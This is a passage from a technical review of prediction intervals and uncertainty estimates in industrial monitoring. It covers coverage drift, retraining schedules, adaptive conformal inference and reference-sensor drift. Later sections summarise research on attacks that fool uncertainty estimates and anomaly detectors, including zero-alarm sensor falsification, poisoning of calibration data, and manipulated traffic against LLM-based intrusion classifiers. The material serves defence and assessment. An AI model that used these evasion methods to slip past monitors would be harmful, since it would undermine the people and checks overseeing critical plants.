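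Prediction intervals can keep their coverage on new data. Volkov and colleagues point out that if a model's errors are the same size everywhere, the intervals stay valid however the inputs change. Vashishtha's intervals remained valid at unseen stations in Delhi, and also for Beijing pollution, weather and traffic speed, with coverage between 91.5% and 92.8%. These figures are averages, and coverage at individual traffic sensors ranged from 73% to 98%. The Delhi intervals also failed in later months, so testing at another site can't replace testing over time.

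Choi recalibrated the carbon monoxide intervals with true values from spring 2005, which raised coverage to 88.6% but made the intervals much wider. The upper limit was typically about 1.4 times the lower limit before recalibration and about 3.6 times afterward. The old intervals were narrower because they reflected the previous year's errors.

### Simulated tests on a reactor and aircraft engines

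In *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins*, Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023) studied a *digital twin*, a model that runs alongside a machine and estimates its state from live data. Theirs uses 12 variables, such as pump speeds and coolant flows, to estimate the peak fuel temperature in an experimental nuclear reactor after a pump failure. No sensor measures this temperature. All the data come from a simulator.

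Operators of such a reactor could not count how often the true temperature fell outside the prediction interval, because they would never learn the true temperature. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the network's epistemic uncertainty could be used to identify wrong estimates. They call this an assessment of "data coverage", by which they mean whether a case resembles the training data. Their main results do not include how often the intervals contained the true temperature.

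They set one limit for uncertainty and one for error, each at the 99th percentile of its values on the training data. With a simple network and MC dropout, the uncertainty limit flagged 98% of the estimates with large errors. The approach worked less well in more complicated accidents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. With an ensemble of ten such networks that also predicted the variance, 12% of the estimates with large errors passed as trustworthy, and these made up a quarter of all the estimates that passed.

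Tuning reduced the number of large errors that went undetected to 3 out of 5,805. However, Wang and colleagues tuned the limits on the same simulated accidents used for the final score, and they changed the definition of a large error in the process. The tuned uncertainty limit was also much higher than any uncertainty in the training data. Finding it required examples of the network failing, which a plant would also have to generate in a simulator.

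*A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (Basora, Viens et al., 2023) compared neural methods for estimating the remaining life of aircraft engines, using part of N-CMAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated engines that wear until they fail. The methods had similar accuracy, and none was clearly best in all situations. Deep ensembles and MC dropout generally gave more cautious uncertainty estimates than Bayesian networks did. A single network that also predicts a variance did surprisingly well, so it is a sensible baseline for this task.

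### Tracking coverage in operation

Since coverage can fall so far within a year, the engineer has to keep measuring it:

1. Log every forecast with its interval, the operating mode and the model version.
2. Add the measured value when it arrives, along with its time of arrival.
3. Compute coverage over a sliding window of recent forecasts, separately for each operating mode, and count misses above and below the interval.
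4. Alert the engineer when coverage falls below a trigger value.
5. Find the cause, then recalibrate or retrain, and test the new version on data later than those used to fit it.

Volkov and colleagues mention 85% coverage as a possible trigger for 90% intervals, but they have not established its false-alarm rate. The engineer can calculate this rate if the measurements are independent. The table compares two window lengths, and its second column gives the chance that a window falls below 85% when the true coverage is still 90%. The last two columns give the approximate number of new measurements before the trigger responds to a real drop in coverage.

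| Window | False trigger | Delay if coverage drops to 80% | Delay if coverage drops to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 measurements | 4% | 60 measurements | 15 measurements |
| 500 measurements | Under 0.1% | 260 measurements | 65 measurements |

The short window responds to the larger drop in about 15 hours with hourly measurements, or about two weeks with one laboratory measurement a day. Because misses tend to cluster, as explained earlier, false triggers will be more common than the table indicates.

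A second trigger, five consecutive misses, can catch sudden failures sooner. If the intervals have 90% coverage and misses are independent, the chance that five given measurements in a row all fall outside their intervals is 1 in 100,000. Such a run is therefore a good reason to stop relying on the forecast at once, even if coverage over the window still looks acceptable.

A trigger shows only that the errors have grown, so the engineer has to rule out a fault or an attack before recalibrating.

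The pattern of misses helps engineers choose between recalibration and retraining. Recalibration with the basic conformal method changes only the width of the intervals, so it is enough if the forecasts are still centred on the measured values but scatter more widely around them. If most misses fall on one side, or the recalibrated intervals are too wide to support a decision, the network needs retraining.

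### Retraining over five years of production

In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026) tested retraining schedules on about 1,200 production batches of a chemical made by their employer, Merck. The batches span five years, during which a supplier moved its production to another site. The model, a random forest rather than a neural network, predicts one quality value for each batch, mainly from measurements of the raw materials.

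Without retraining, the 90% intervals had less than 90% coverage, both after the supplier's move and during slower drift. Coverage rose steadily with more frequent retraining and approached 90% when Gao and colleagues retrained the model every five batches, roughly every ten days. They show these results in a chart and do not state the exact values.

The benefit for the forecasts themselves is less clear. In one comparison, retraining every five batches reduced out-of-range predictions by about 80%. In another, it reduced the worst errors by only 25–30% after the supplier's move and by 10–15% during gradual drift. The two comparisons may use different definitions of a bad prediction. Retraining every 100 batches improved the forecasts little.

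Gao and colleagues also compared training on the latest 100 batches with training on the whole history. With frequent retraining, both worked about equally well after the sudden change, but the whole history gave steadier results during gradual drift. Training only on recent batches drops data from a supplier that the plant no longer uses, but it also drops patterns that return every summer. Searching for new model settings at each retraining increased training time by 40–60% and did not improve the final coverage.

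As in the filling tank example, average coverage hid lower coverage in the most important cases. *Control limits* mark the range in which a quality value should stay. Coverage fell below 90% for batches near these limits, especially the upper one. The forecasts were also less accurate near the upper limit. Gao and colleagues think the most likely reason is that some causes of extreme values are missing from the recorded data.

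The intervals helped find bad batches. The forecast alone identified 1.9% of the batches that ended up outside the control limits. When Gao and colleagues instead flagged every batch whose interval crossed a limit, they found about 80%, but they do not report how many good batches this rule also flags. With frequent retraining, the intervals were about half as wide as the range between the limits. At that width, the rule flags every batch whose forecast is within about a quarter of the range of either limit, which could be a large share of production.

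Gao and colleagues prefer a fixed retraining schedule to a trigger, because a trigger responds only after the model has made bad predictions. A fixed schedule suits a process with a few batches a week and a model that trains quickly. But retraining can make a model miss faults or attacks, as it did with the SWaT detector described earlier. Each retrained version should therefore pass a test on recorded faults before it replaces the old one.

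### Adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts the width of the interval after every measurement. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Split conformal prediction computes the interval from a fixed miss rate α. The adaptive version uses a working value α(t) that changes over time:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

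Here α is the site's target miss rate, err(t) is 1 if the measured value fell outside the interval and 0 if not, and γ is a step size that the engineer chooses. A miss lowers the working value, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it slightly. At α = 0.1, a miss moves the value nine times as far as a hit, so the value stays level only if one measurement in ten is a miss.

When the updates from time 1 to time T are added together, all the intermediate values cancel:

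α(T+1) − α(1) = γ × (T × α − number of misses)

Dividing by γ × T gives the difference between the actual and the intended miss rate:

actual miss rate − α = [α(1) − α(T+1)] / (γ × T)

The working value stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When it is below 0, the interval is unbounded and cannot miss, so the value rises. When it is above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the value falls. Starting from α(1) = 0.1, the observed miss rate after T measurements therefore differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γ × T). At γ = 0.05, this is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 measurements and 0.19 points after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of data, even if the data are not exchangeable.

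Here are five steps for a tank-level forecast with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. The half-width is the k-th smallest of 99 past errors, where k is 100 × (1 − α(t)), rounded up.

| Step | α(t) | k | Half-width | Actual error | Miss? | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90 | 5.0 cm | 3.0 cm | No | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 90 | 5.0 cm | 7.0 cm | Yes | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94 | 5.6 cm | 8.0 cm | Yes | 0.015 |
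| 4 | 0.015 | 99 | 9.0 cm | 8.5 cm | No | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98 | 7.8 cm | 8.8 cm | Yes | −0.025 |

After step 5, the working value is negative, so the next interval has no limits. Each hit raises the value by only 0.005, and with 99 past errors, an interval is finite only if the value is at least 0.01, so the seven intervals after step 5 are all unlimited. A controller can't use such an interval as a forecast, but can treat it as a signal to switch to a fallback.

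Unlimited intervals become rarer if recent errors replace the oldest ones in the calibration set, because the set then reflects the current scatter. Vashishtha tested this rolling window, adaptive conformal inference, and a combination of both on the Delhi forecasts:

| Method | Coverage, second half of the year | Coverage, final third | Mean width (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calibration set | 75.8% | 49.8% | 95 |
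| Rolling window | 84.0% | 79.9% | 127 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 84.7% | 90.5% | 139 |
| Both | 89.0% | 96.2% | 170 |

The combination came closest to 90% over the whole period, but its intervals were 78% wider than the original ones and covered too many values in the final third. Adaptive conformal inference alone fell five points short overall. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because at γ = 0.05 the formula would still allow a gap of 10.6 points after 180 daily measurements, or about half a year.

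### Failures that the long-run guarantee allows

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it applies only to average coverage over the data stream. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, add that it does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time, and that even uninformative intervals can satisfy it. For example, a system that repeatedly outputs nine unlimited intervals and then an empty one would have exactly 90% coverage without using any data.

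Suppose a valve jams, and every forecast error from then on is larger than all 99 past errors. At γ = 0.005, the method misses 21 times in a row before its intervals become infinitely wide. With hourly measurements, the intervals are wrong for most of a day. At γ = 0.05, the method misses only three times, but the interval width also fluctuates sharply in normal operation.

Under the guarantee, later hits can offset these failures. After 21 misses, 189 hits in a row bring the average back to exactly 90%, but they don't help if the tank overflowed during those 21 hours. The trigger for consecutive misses is therefore still necessary alongside an adaptive method.

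Liang and colleagues propose testing for a change in the errors and discarding the older calibration data when the test detects one. They prove that no method can do much better, whether the change is sudden or gradual. However, their proof assumes that measurements are independent, and successive sensor readings are not.

### When true values arrive late

Adaptive conformal inference sets each prediction interval using whether the previous one missed the sensor value, so that value must be available first. This is possible for forecasts one minute ahead, but not for forecasts one day ahead.

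If the system forecasts the level 24 hours ahead every hour, again with γ = 0.05, it issues about 24 wrong intervals after the valve jams before it receives the first miss. The intervals become unlimited after three misses, so the system issues about 27 wrong intervals in all. The other 24 misses then arrive one by one, and each lowers the working value by another 0.045, until it is near −1.1. Each hit raises the value by only 0.005, so the intervals stay unlimited for roughly nine more days, even if the engineer has long since repaired the valve. A smaller γ does not shorten this period, because every miss still takes nine hits to offset.

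After a known repair, the engineer should therefore reset the working value and record the reset, since the long-run guarantee restarts from that point. Forecasting one hour ahead with the same network also helps, because those errors are known within an hour and can reveal a problem before the 24-hour errors are available. They are only an early warning, since a model can be accurate one hour ahead and poor a day ahead.

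The delay may have been much longer in Delhi, where the forecasts reach up to 30 days ahead. Vashishtha's description of the adaptive update includes no delay, so coverage could be lower in live use than in the test.

A part's true remaining life is known only when it fails, and maintenance staff try to replace parts before that. Some intervals can still be checked. If the interval for a bearing was 20 to 30 days and the bearing is still running on day 31, the interval missed. If staff replaced the bearing on day 15, nobody knows whether the interval was right. Leaving out all replaced parts would bias the count towards parts that failed early. The engineer should report hits, misses and unknown cases separately, and can reduce the number of unknown cases by having staff measure the wear on replaced parts.

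### When true values never arrive

Some methods try to correct the intervals using only new inputs. Choi tested two of them on the carbon monoxide data. One assumes that the relationship between the inputs and the true value has not changed. The other assumes that the sensors still respond the same way to a given concentration in given weather.

| Correction | Spring to autumn | 2004 to 2005 |
|---|---|---|
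| None | 75.1% | 43.7% |
| Assumes a stable relationship between inputs and true value | 73.3% | 45.1% |
| Assumes a stable sensor response | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Uses true values from the new period | 89.9% | 88.6% |

Both corrections made coverage worse in autumn and helped only slightly the following year. The pattern was similar for intrusion detectors, whose calibration could be repaired with labelled samples of new traffic but not with old data. Choi notes that the assumption about the sensors cannot be verified by matching the new inputs.

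A correction estimated without true values can lower coverage even when nothing has changed. Choi calculated this effect for a sensor that responds only weakly to the quantity of interest, with 2,000 new readings and the true sensor response known. Estimating an unnecessary correction lowered coverage from 90% to 83.9%. A larger calibration set from the old period would not fix this, because the error comes from the new readings.

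Another option is to estimate the true value from several imperfect sensors. In *Neural Conjugate Aggregation*, Aytin, Demir and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to do this without any true values. On field data from three air-quality sensors in the same place, the model's own 90% intervals contained the reference value only 80.8% of the time. The team also calibrated the model on artificial "true values" drawn from it, but this barely changed the intervals, because a model's own output can't reveal its errors.

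A site with no permanent reference should therefore collect some true values, for example by installing a portable instrument for a few weeks in each season. A hundred measurements spread over different conditions are more useful than thousands from one afternoon. If this is impossible, as with the reactor's fuel temperature, the engineer has to rely on simulations and physical limits, and should not claim that field data support the stated coverage.

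### When the reference sensor drifts

All these corrections treat the reference measurement as the truth. If the reference drifts, the correction carries its error into the forecasts.

Suppose deposits make a level sensor read 6 cm low, and the engineer keeps retraining the forecaster on its readings. At a true level of 2.90 m, the sensor reads 2.84 m, and the forecaster predicts 2.84 m with an interval from 2.79 to 2.89 m. The log records a hit because the interval contains the sensor's reading, but the true level is above the interval. Adaptive conformal inference has the same problem, since it computes err(t) from the same sensor's readings. Logged coverage can stay at 90% while the intervals nearly always miss the true level.

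Aytin and colleagues' model must assume that one sensor, the *anchor*, reads correctly, and it adjusts the others to match, so a bad anchor can increase the error. On simulated data, choosing the worst of three sensors as the anchor raised the typical error from 1.8 to 10.3. On one field dataset, the worse of two anchors gave 1.8 times the error of the better one. On the dataset with three sensors at the same place, the choice made little difference. These tests did not include a drifting anchor, but one could cause similar errors as it gets worse.

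An independent measurement, such as a manual reading of the tank level, can reveal sensor drift. If the random differences between the sensor and manual readings have a standard deviation of about 2 cm, the average of four comparisons has a standard error of about 1 cm, so a drift of 3 cm would stand out. A second sensor of the same type is a weaker check, because deposits may affect both in the same way.

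The engineer can also keep an unchanged copy of the original forecaster running alongside the updated one. If their forecasts slowly diverge, either the process or the reference has changed, and a manual reading can help show which. The site should set a limit on the difference between the forecasts, well below its safety margin, and stop automatic corrections at that limit until someone has checked the reference sensor.

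## Attackers who manipulate the inputs

Sensor drift and new kinds of traffic cause errors more or less by chance, but an attacker can search for inputs on which the model is both wrong and confident. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "benign" for one in 100,000 possible versions of an attack script. Ordinary variation would almost never produce that version, but an attacker who can try variants on a similar model has to find it only once. Similarly, prediction intervals with 99% coverage miss 1% of cases, and an attacker can try to produce only cases that the intervals miss.

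### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attack. An *overconfidence attack* lowers the reported uncertainty so that a wrong prediction passes without review. An *underconfidence attack* raises it so that operators disregard the system or have too many cases to review.

Neither attack has to change the prediction. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made networks more confident in wrong predictions than in correct ones without changing accuracy. Their attack worked against softmax scores, deep ensembles and MC dropout. Operators who monitor only accuracy would not notice the damage.

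Researchers once hoped that Bayesian uncertainty would expose such attacks. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) found that Bayesian networks misclassified manipulated images but assigned them higher uncertainty. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues re-examined later claims of this kind and traced them to programming errors. One network, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, had a reported accuracy of 97% on manipulated digits, which fell to 2% once they corrected the code.

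They also tested whether rejecting uncertain predictions removes the manipulated images. On their scale, random rejection scores 50%. Against an attack on both accuracy and uncertainty, MC dropout scored 27% and variational inference 20% on digits, so both rejected mostly genuine images. HMC scored 60% on digits but only 41% on pictures of clothing. HMC's more exact Bayesian sampling gave some resistance, but not enough to rely on.

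Deep ensembles did well under ordinary shift but badly under attack. Ledda and colleagues found a five-member ensemble the least robust of the methods they compared and MC dropout the most robust. The strongest attacks cut the ensemble's variance to about a millionth, compared with a ten-thousandth for dropout. They suggest that more members might help but did not test this.

Single-pass methods can fail even more completely. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) rejected 90% of unfamiliar images before the attack and 2% after it. Tests under drift therefore don't show how well a method will perform under attack.

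Keeping the model secret helps only a little. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes attacks on a network that predicts wine quality. An attacker who did not know the network's design did almost as well as one who knew everything, and an attacker with a third of the training data was weaker but still effective. Arce and colleagues also found it easier to raise uncertainty on familiar images than to lower it on unfamiliar ones. Flooding analysts with doubtful cases may therefore be easier than hiding an intrusion.

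Most of this evidence comes from images, where the attacker could alter every pixel. An attacker on a network has less freedom, because a flow's statistics must be consistent with each other and the machine at the other end of the connection determines some of them.

### Conformal label sets on manipulated traffic

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tested conformal label sets under this kind of restriction. Li fine-tuned three language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to read a flow's features as text and choose among five labels. The label sets had a coverage target of 95%.

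The simulated attacker controls features such as the number of packets and bytes it sends. Li altered these features at random, by up to 0.15 on a normalised scale, and adjusted related features to keep each record consistent. The table gives the results for one model, LLaMA3-8B.

| Dataset | Coverage, calibrated on unaltered flows | Coverage, calibrated on altered flows | Labels per set after recalibration | True label ranked first |
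|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 94.6% | About 1 | 92% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 95.0% | 4.2 | 32% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 96.7% | Several | 15% |

Calibrating on flows altered in the same way as the test flows restored coverage on all three benchmarks, because the two groups of flows were exchangeable again. However, the sets for CIC-IDS-2018 were nearly useless. They contained 4.2 of the five labels on average, and random sets of that size would contain the true label 84% of the time. With alterations of up to 0.30, the average set grew to 4.5 labels. Recalibration moves the threshold but cannot restore the model's ranking of the labels, which was worse than guessing on RT-IoT2022.

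The other two language models and a set of boosted decision trees showed the same pattern, so the failure is not limited to one design. Reweighting the old calibration flows, a standard correction, did not solve the problem. After reweighting, coverage on CIC-IDS-2018 was 39%, and coverage on RT-IoT2022 with the larger alterations varied from 16% to 73% between samples.

Each test used 300 calibration flows and 300 test flows, and Li repeated it with three random samples. A single test of that size cannot distinguish 95% coverage from 93%, but a fall to 39% is too large to be due to chance. The averages also hid low coverage in rare classes, where it fell as low as 48%. Using a separate threshold for each class largely fixed this.

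A site that adopts this method would apply the new threshold to ordinary users' flows too, so analysts could receive many large sets when nobody is attacking. Li advises checking how often unaltered traffic goes to an analyst before treating a high rate as a sign of attack.

### An attacker who can query the model

After testing random alterations, Li set a harder test by letting the attacker choose the most damaging of 20 alterations. When the attacker judged them with a separate model, coverage stayed near 95%, although up to 72% of correct predictions became wrong. When the attacker could query the target's own score, coverage on CIC-IDS-2018 fell to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and 76–79% for Qwen3-8B. Twenty attempts is few, and Li did not test an attacker who also knows the threshold. Sites should at least restrict raw scores to those who need them.

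Li proves a limit on the loss:

coverage under attack ≥ 1 − α − δ

Here δ is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of error scores in calibration and under attack. It is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. Coverage is the probability of one such event, a score at or below the threshold, so the attack can't lower it by more than δ. With a 95% target and δ = 0.10, coverage is at least 85%.

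Nobody knows δ before the attack. Measured coverage of 76% shows afterwards only that δ was at least 0.19, and the next attacker may cause a larger shift. The bound therefore helps to explain a measured failure but cannot be used to certify a system in advance.

A second proof avoids the problem by removing every feature that the attacker can change. The attack leaves the remaining features unchanged, so the score and the label set stay the same. This holds even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the true label.

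Removing only the features an attacker controls leaves in place other features that depend on them. For example, an attacker who changes the packet count also changes the packet rate. Li altered the controlled features at random and removed every other feature that changed as a result. This method can miss dependencies that the random changes don't trigger.

On RT-IoT2022, the models that used all features were over 99% accurate on unaltered flows, but their coverage fell below 1% under the query attack. With only the unreachable features, none of 180 attack attempts changed the input, so coverage was unaffected, but accuracy on unaltered traffic was 7 to 14 percentage points lower. Removing the controlled features but keeping the dependent ones lowered accuracy by only about five points, and the attack then reduced coverage by 0.5 to 1 point. That comparison used one model and one dataset.

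The exact guarantee holds only if the list of features an attacker cannot change is correct. Li's list for RT-IoT2022 includes the flow's duration and the number of reply packets, but an attacker can often prolong a connection by waiting and influence the replies by choosing what to request. An engineer should test such assumptions on the site's network before relying on the proof.

### False readings inside the interval

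An attacker who controls a sensor's signal in a plant can report false values that stay inside the prediction interval, so the detector raises no alarm. A wider interval allows larger deviations from the forecast. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a 95% interval is ±3.9 cm and a 99.9% interval is ±6.6 cm. The wider interval cuts false alarms by a factor of 50 but lets the attacker falsify a reading by 2.7 cm more.

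Small falsifications can also add up. Suppose a forecaster predicts the next tank level from the last reported ones, and an attacker makes the reported level fall another centimetre below the true level each minute. After an hour, the report is 60 cm too low, but no single reading was far from its forecast because each forecast was based on earlier false readings.

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) analyses attackers who have complete knowledge of the plant's dynamics and its detector. A *zero-alarm attack* keeps the detector's error measure at or below the threshold at every step. An operator might notice that the usual false alarms have stopped, so the paper also considers attacks that let them continue as normal. A sudden absence of false alarms is therefore worth investigating, but an attack may be under way even when they continue.

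Urbina, Cardenas and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, propose a measure for comparing detectors. For each threshold, the engineer plots the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows a smaller deviation at the same false-alarm rate. They also reviewed earlier work and found that many published detection schemes do not limit the effect of stealthy attacks.

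This measure relates an interval's width to physical harm. If a pump stops when the reported level is 30 cm below the overflow, an undetected deviation of 20 cm leaves a margin of 10 cm, but with a deviation of 40 cm the tank can overflow without an alarm.

Urbina and colleagues compare detectors that judge each reading separately with *stateful* ones, which accumulate errors over time. For example, a stateful detector could add up the part of each error above 3 cm and raise an alarm when the total reaches 20 cm. Ignoring noise, a constant error of 5 cm would trigger it after ten readings, even though every reading is inside a ±6.6 cm interval. But a stateful detector also fails if the forecasts follow the false readings, because each error then stays small. The forecast needs an input that the attacker does not control, such as readings from the flow meters in the balance equation described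 earlier.

Attackers may need to control only a few sensors to evade detection. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites work on SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, in which attackers had to control an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors to hide real attacks from a neural detector. Replaying old readings was much less effective in another study, and did poorly when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the monitored features.

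*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026) reports an attack on simulated power grids that evaded learned detectors 82% of the time with only 10% of the sensors compromised. It evaded a standard statistical test of the residuals at about the same rate. Another attack, which controlled every sensor, evaded the statistical test 96% of the time but the learned detectors only 12% of the time. A plant should therefore test each kind of detector separately, and may gain from using both.

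### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker who can alter the calibration set can change every later interval. In the earlier example, the half-width for 99% coverage was the 990th smallest of 999 calibration errors. If an attacker replaces ten of the errors with very large ones, the 990th smallest is one of the false values, and the attacker can make the intervals wide enough to hide a false reading. At 99.9% coverage, the half-width is the largest of the 999 errors, so the attacker needs to replace only one.

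Making the intervals too narrow is harder. If the attacker replaces the ten largest errors with zeros, the half-width becomes the 980th smallest genuine error, and coverage falls from 99% to about 98%. That doubles the number of false alarms but does not disable the detector.

Continuous recalibration gives an attacker more opportunities. With the settings used earlier for adaptive conformal inference, three misses in a row made the interval unlimited. An attacker who causes three obvious errors could then report almost any value without causing a fourth miss. This is another reason to switch to a fallback whenever the interval becomes unlimited.

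*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a defence for classifiers. The engineer assumes that an attacker has altered the features of at most k calibration cases within fixed limits, computes the worst threshold that could result, and enlarges the label sets to allow for it. The guarantee holds only if k and the limits are large enough to cover the actual attack. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also covers poisoned training data. It treats protection against removing labels from a set separately from protection against adding them. Both matter, because removing "port scan" can hide an attack and adding it to every set wastes analysts' time.

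Poisoned training data can also reverse a ranking of detectors. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* compares eleven detectors on SWaT. Mixing attack samples into the supposedly normal training data did more harm than adding noise to the features. LOF, KNN and ABOD, three of the best detectors on clean data, deteriorated the most.

### Defences and the evidence for them

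In *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), estimates of a machine's remaining life guide a maintenance system in which a language model issues work orders. The paper assumes that under attack "the interval carries no coverage guarantee", and it uses the interval only as one part of a physical check on the estimates.

The check uses the rule that a machine's remaining life, up to a cap, falls by one cycle with each operating cycle and never rises. The system uses this rule to project the last 30 accepted estimates to the current cycle, then compares the new estimate with their median. If the new estimate is too far above or below the median, or its interval extends too far below zero, the system sends the case to a person. This limits how far an attacker can shift an estimate undetected, and the engineer can calculate the limit.

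The table compares this check with other defences on simulated aircraft engines. It gives the share of healthy cases in which an attacker could trigger a false order for immediate maintenance. The adaptive attacker knows the defence and works around it.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Training on manipulated data | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Rejecting wide ensemble spread | 23.5% | 92.5% |
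| Mahalanobis distance | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physical check | 0.6% | 4.6% |

Mahalanobis distance looks perfect against the fixed attack but fails in half of the cases against the adaptive attacker. A supplier's test with a fixed collection of attacks is therefore weak evidence of security. The physical check sent 2.7% of normal cases to a person, within its 5% target. It also stopped a one-time attacker from making a failing engine look safe, which a fixed range of permitted values failed to do.

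The 4.6% applies to an attacker with one attempt against a clean history. A patient attacker who moved the estimate in small steps corrupted the history and succeeded in 63.8% of healthy cases. When Arunkumar and colleagues updated the reference only at inspections every 25 cycles, the success rate fell to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, because the reference was out of date. They assumed the patient attacker could choose any estimate within reach, so these rates are upper limits for that attack.

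Training on manipulated examples works better in some image tests. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, an ensemble trained this way rejected 98% of unfamiliar images before the attack and 90% after it, while an ordinary ensemble rejected 53% before and 39% after. Given the result for engines, this training is best treated as an additional layer of defense.

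Protecting the signals addresses the cause more directly. According to *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), fully authenticating sensor signals would prevent falsification at the process level but somewhat impair normal operation. An attacker could still take over the computer that runs the detector. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* proposes an attack that alters only the arrival times of network observations, so checking their values would not reveal it. Authenticating even a few independent sensors still helps, because concealment becomes less effective as the attacker controls fewer signals.

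Two further proposals deal with stealthy attacks. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) estimates in real time whether a hidden attack could push the plant into an unsafe state before the detector reacts, and warns operators if this becomes likely. The warning does not require evidence of an attack under way, so operators can add a safety margin early. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso et al., 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI for a detector light enough for small controllers. As explained earlier, F1 does not measure how many separate attacks a detector found.

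None of these defences prevents an attacker from forcing abstention. When Arunkumar and colleagues manipulated the readings to trigger the physical check, the system referred 96.1% of cases to a person. The machine received no wrong orders, but the automatic system was effectively out of service. They suggest treating an unusual rise in referrals across many machines as a sign of attack and limiting referrals per machine, but they tested neither measure. A site that relies on abstention also needs a fallback that works without the analysts, such as fixed maintenance intervals or a plain controller that stops a pump at a set level.

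## Judging a safety claim that rests on uncertainty estimates

A supplier may claim that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous events, or that a model's prediction intervals contain the true value 99% of the time. The assessor can start by working out how much testing is needed to support such a figure, because many claims rest on too little.

### What a test without failures can show

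Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 47,000 trials.

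Independent trials accumulate slowly in a plant. If a tank fills once a day and each fill counts as one trial, 30,000 fills take 82 years. As explained earlier, reading the sensor more often doesn't add independent trials.

The trials also have to resemble future operation. A million failure-free hours at other sites are weak evidence if those sites have different traffic or equipment, and no evidence about a maintenance mode that nobody used during those hours. Retraining also produces a new model with no record of its own. If a site retrains every ten days, each version runs for ten fills, and ten fills without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

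### Safety integrity levels and the limits of testing

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures. The limit is a probability of failure per demand for a safety function that acts at most once a year, and a rate per hour for one that acts more often or continuously. The table also shows how much failure-free testing would be needed to demonstrate each limit at 95% confidence.

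| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Clean operation needed, one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

These limits apply to the whole safety function, including the sensor and the valve, so a neural network could use only part of the allowance. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop the software, and no number of trials without a failure can substitute for meeting them.

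*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, makes the classic argument against proving very low failure rates by testing. It considers a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which is stricter than SIL 4. At that rate, a single copy of the software would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

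Extrapolating from past bug fixes doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But someone has to determine whether each answer is right, which means labelling the flows if the system is a flow classifier. In simulated trials the right answers are already known, but the result then depends on how well the simulator reproduces the plant.

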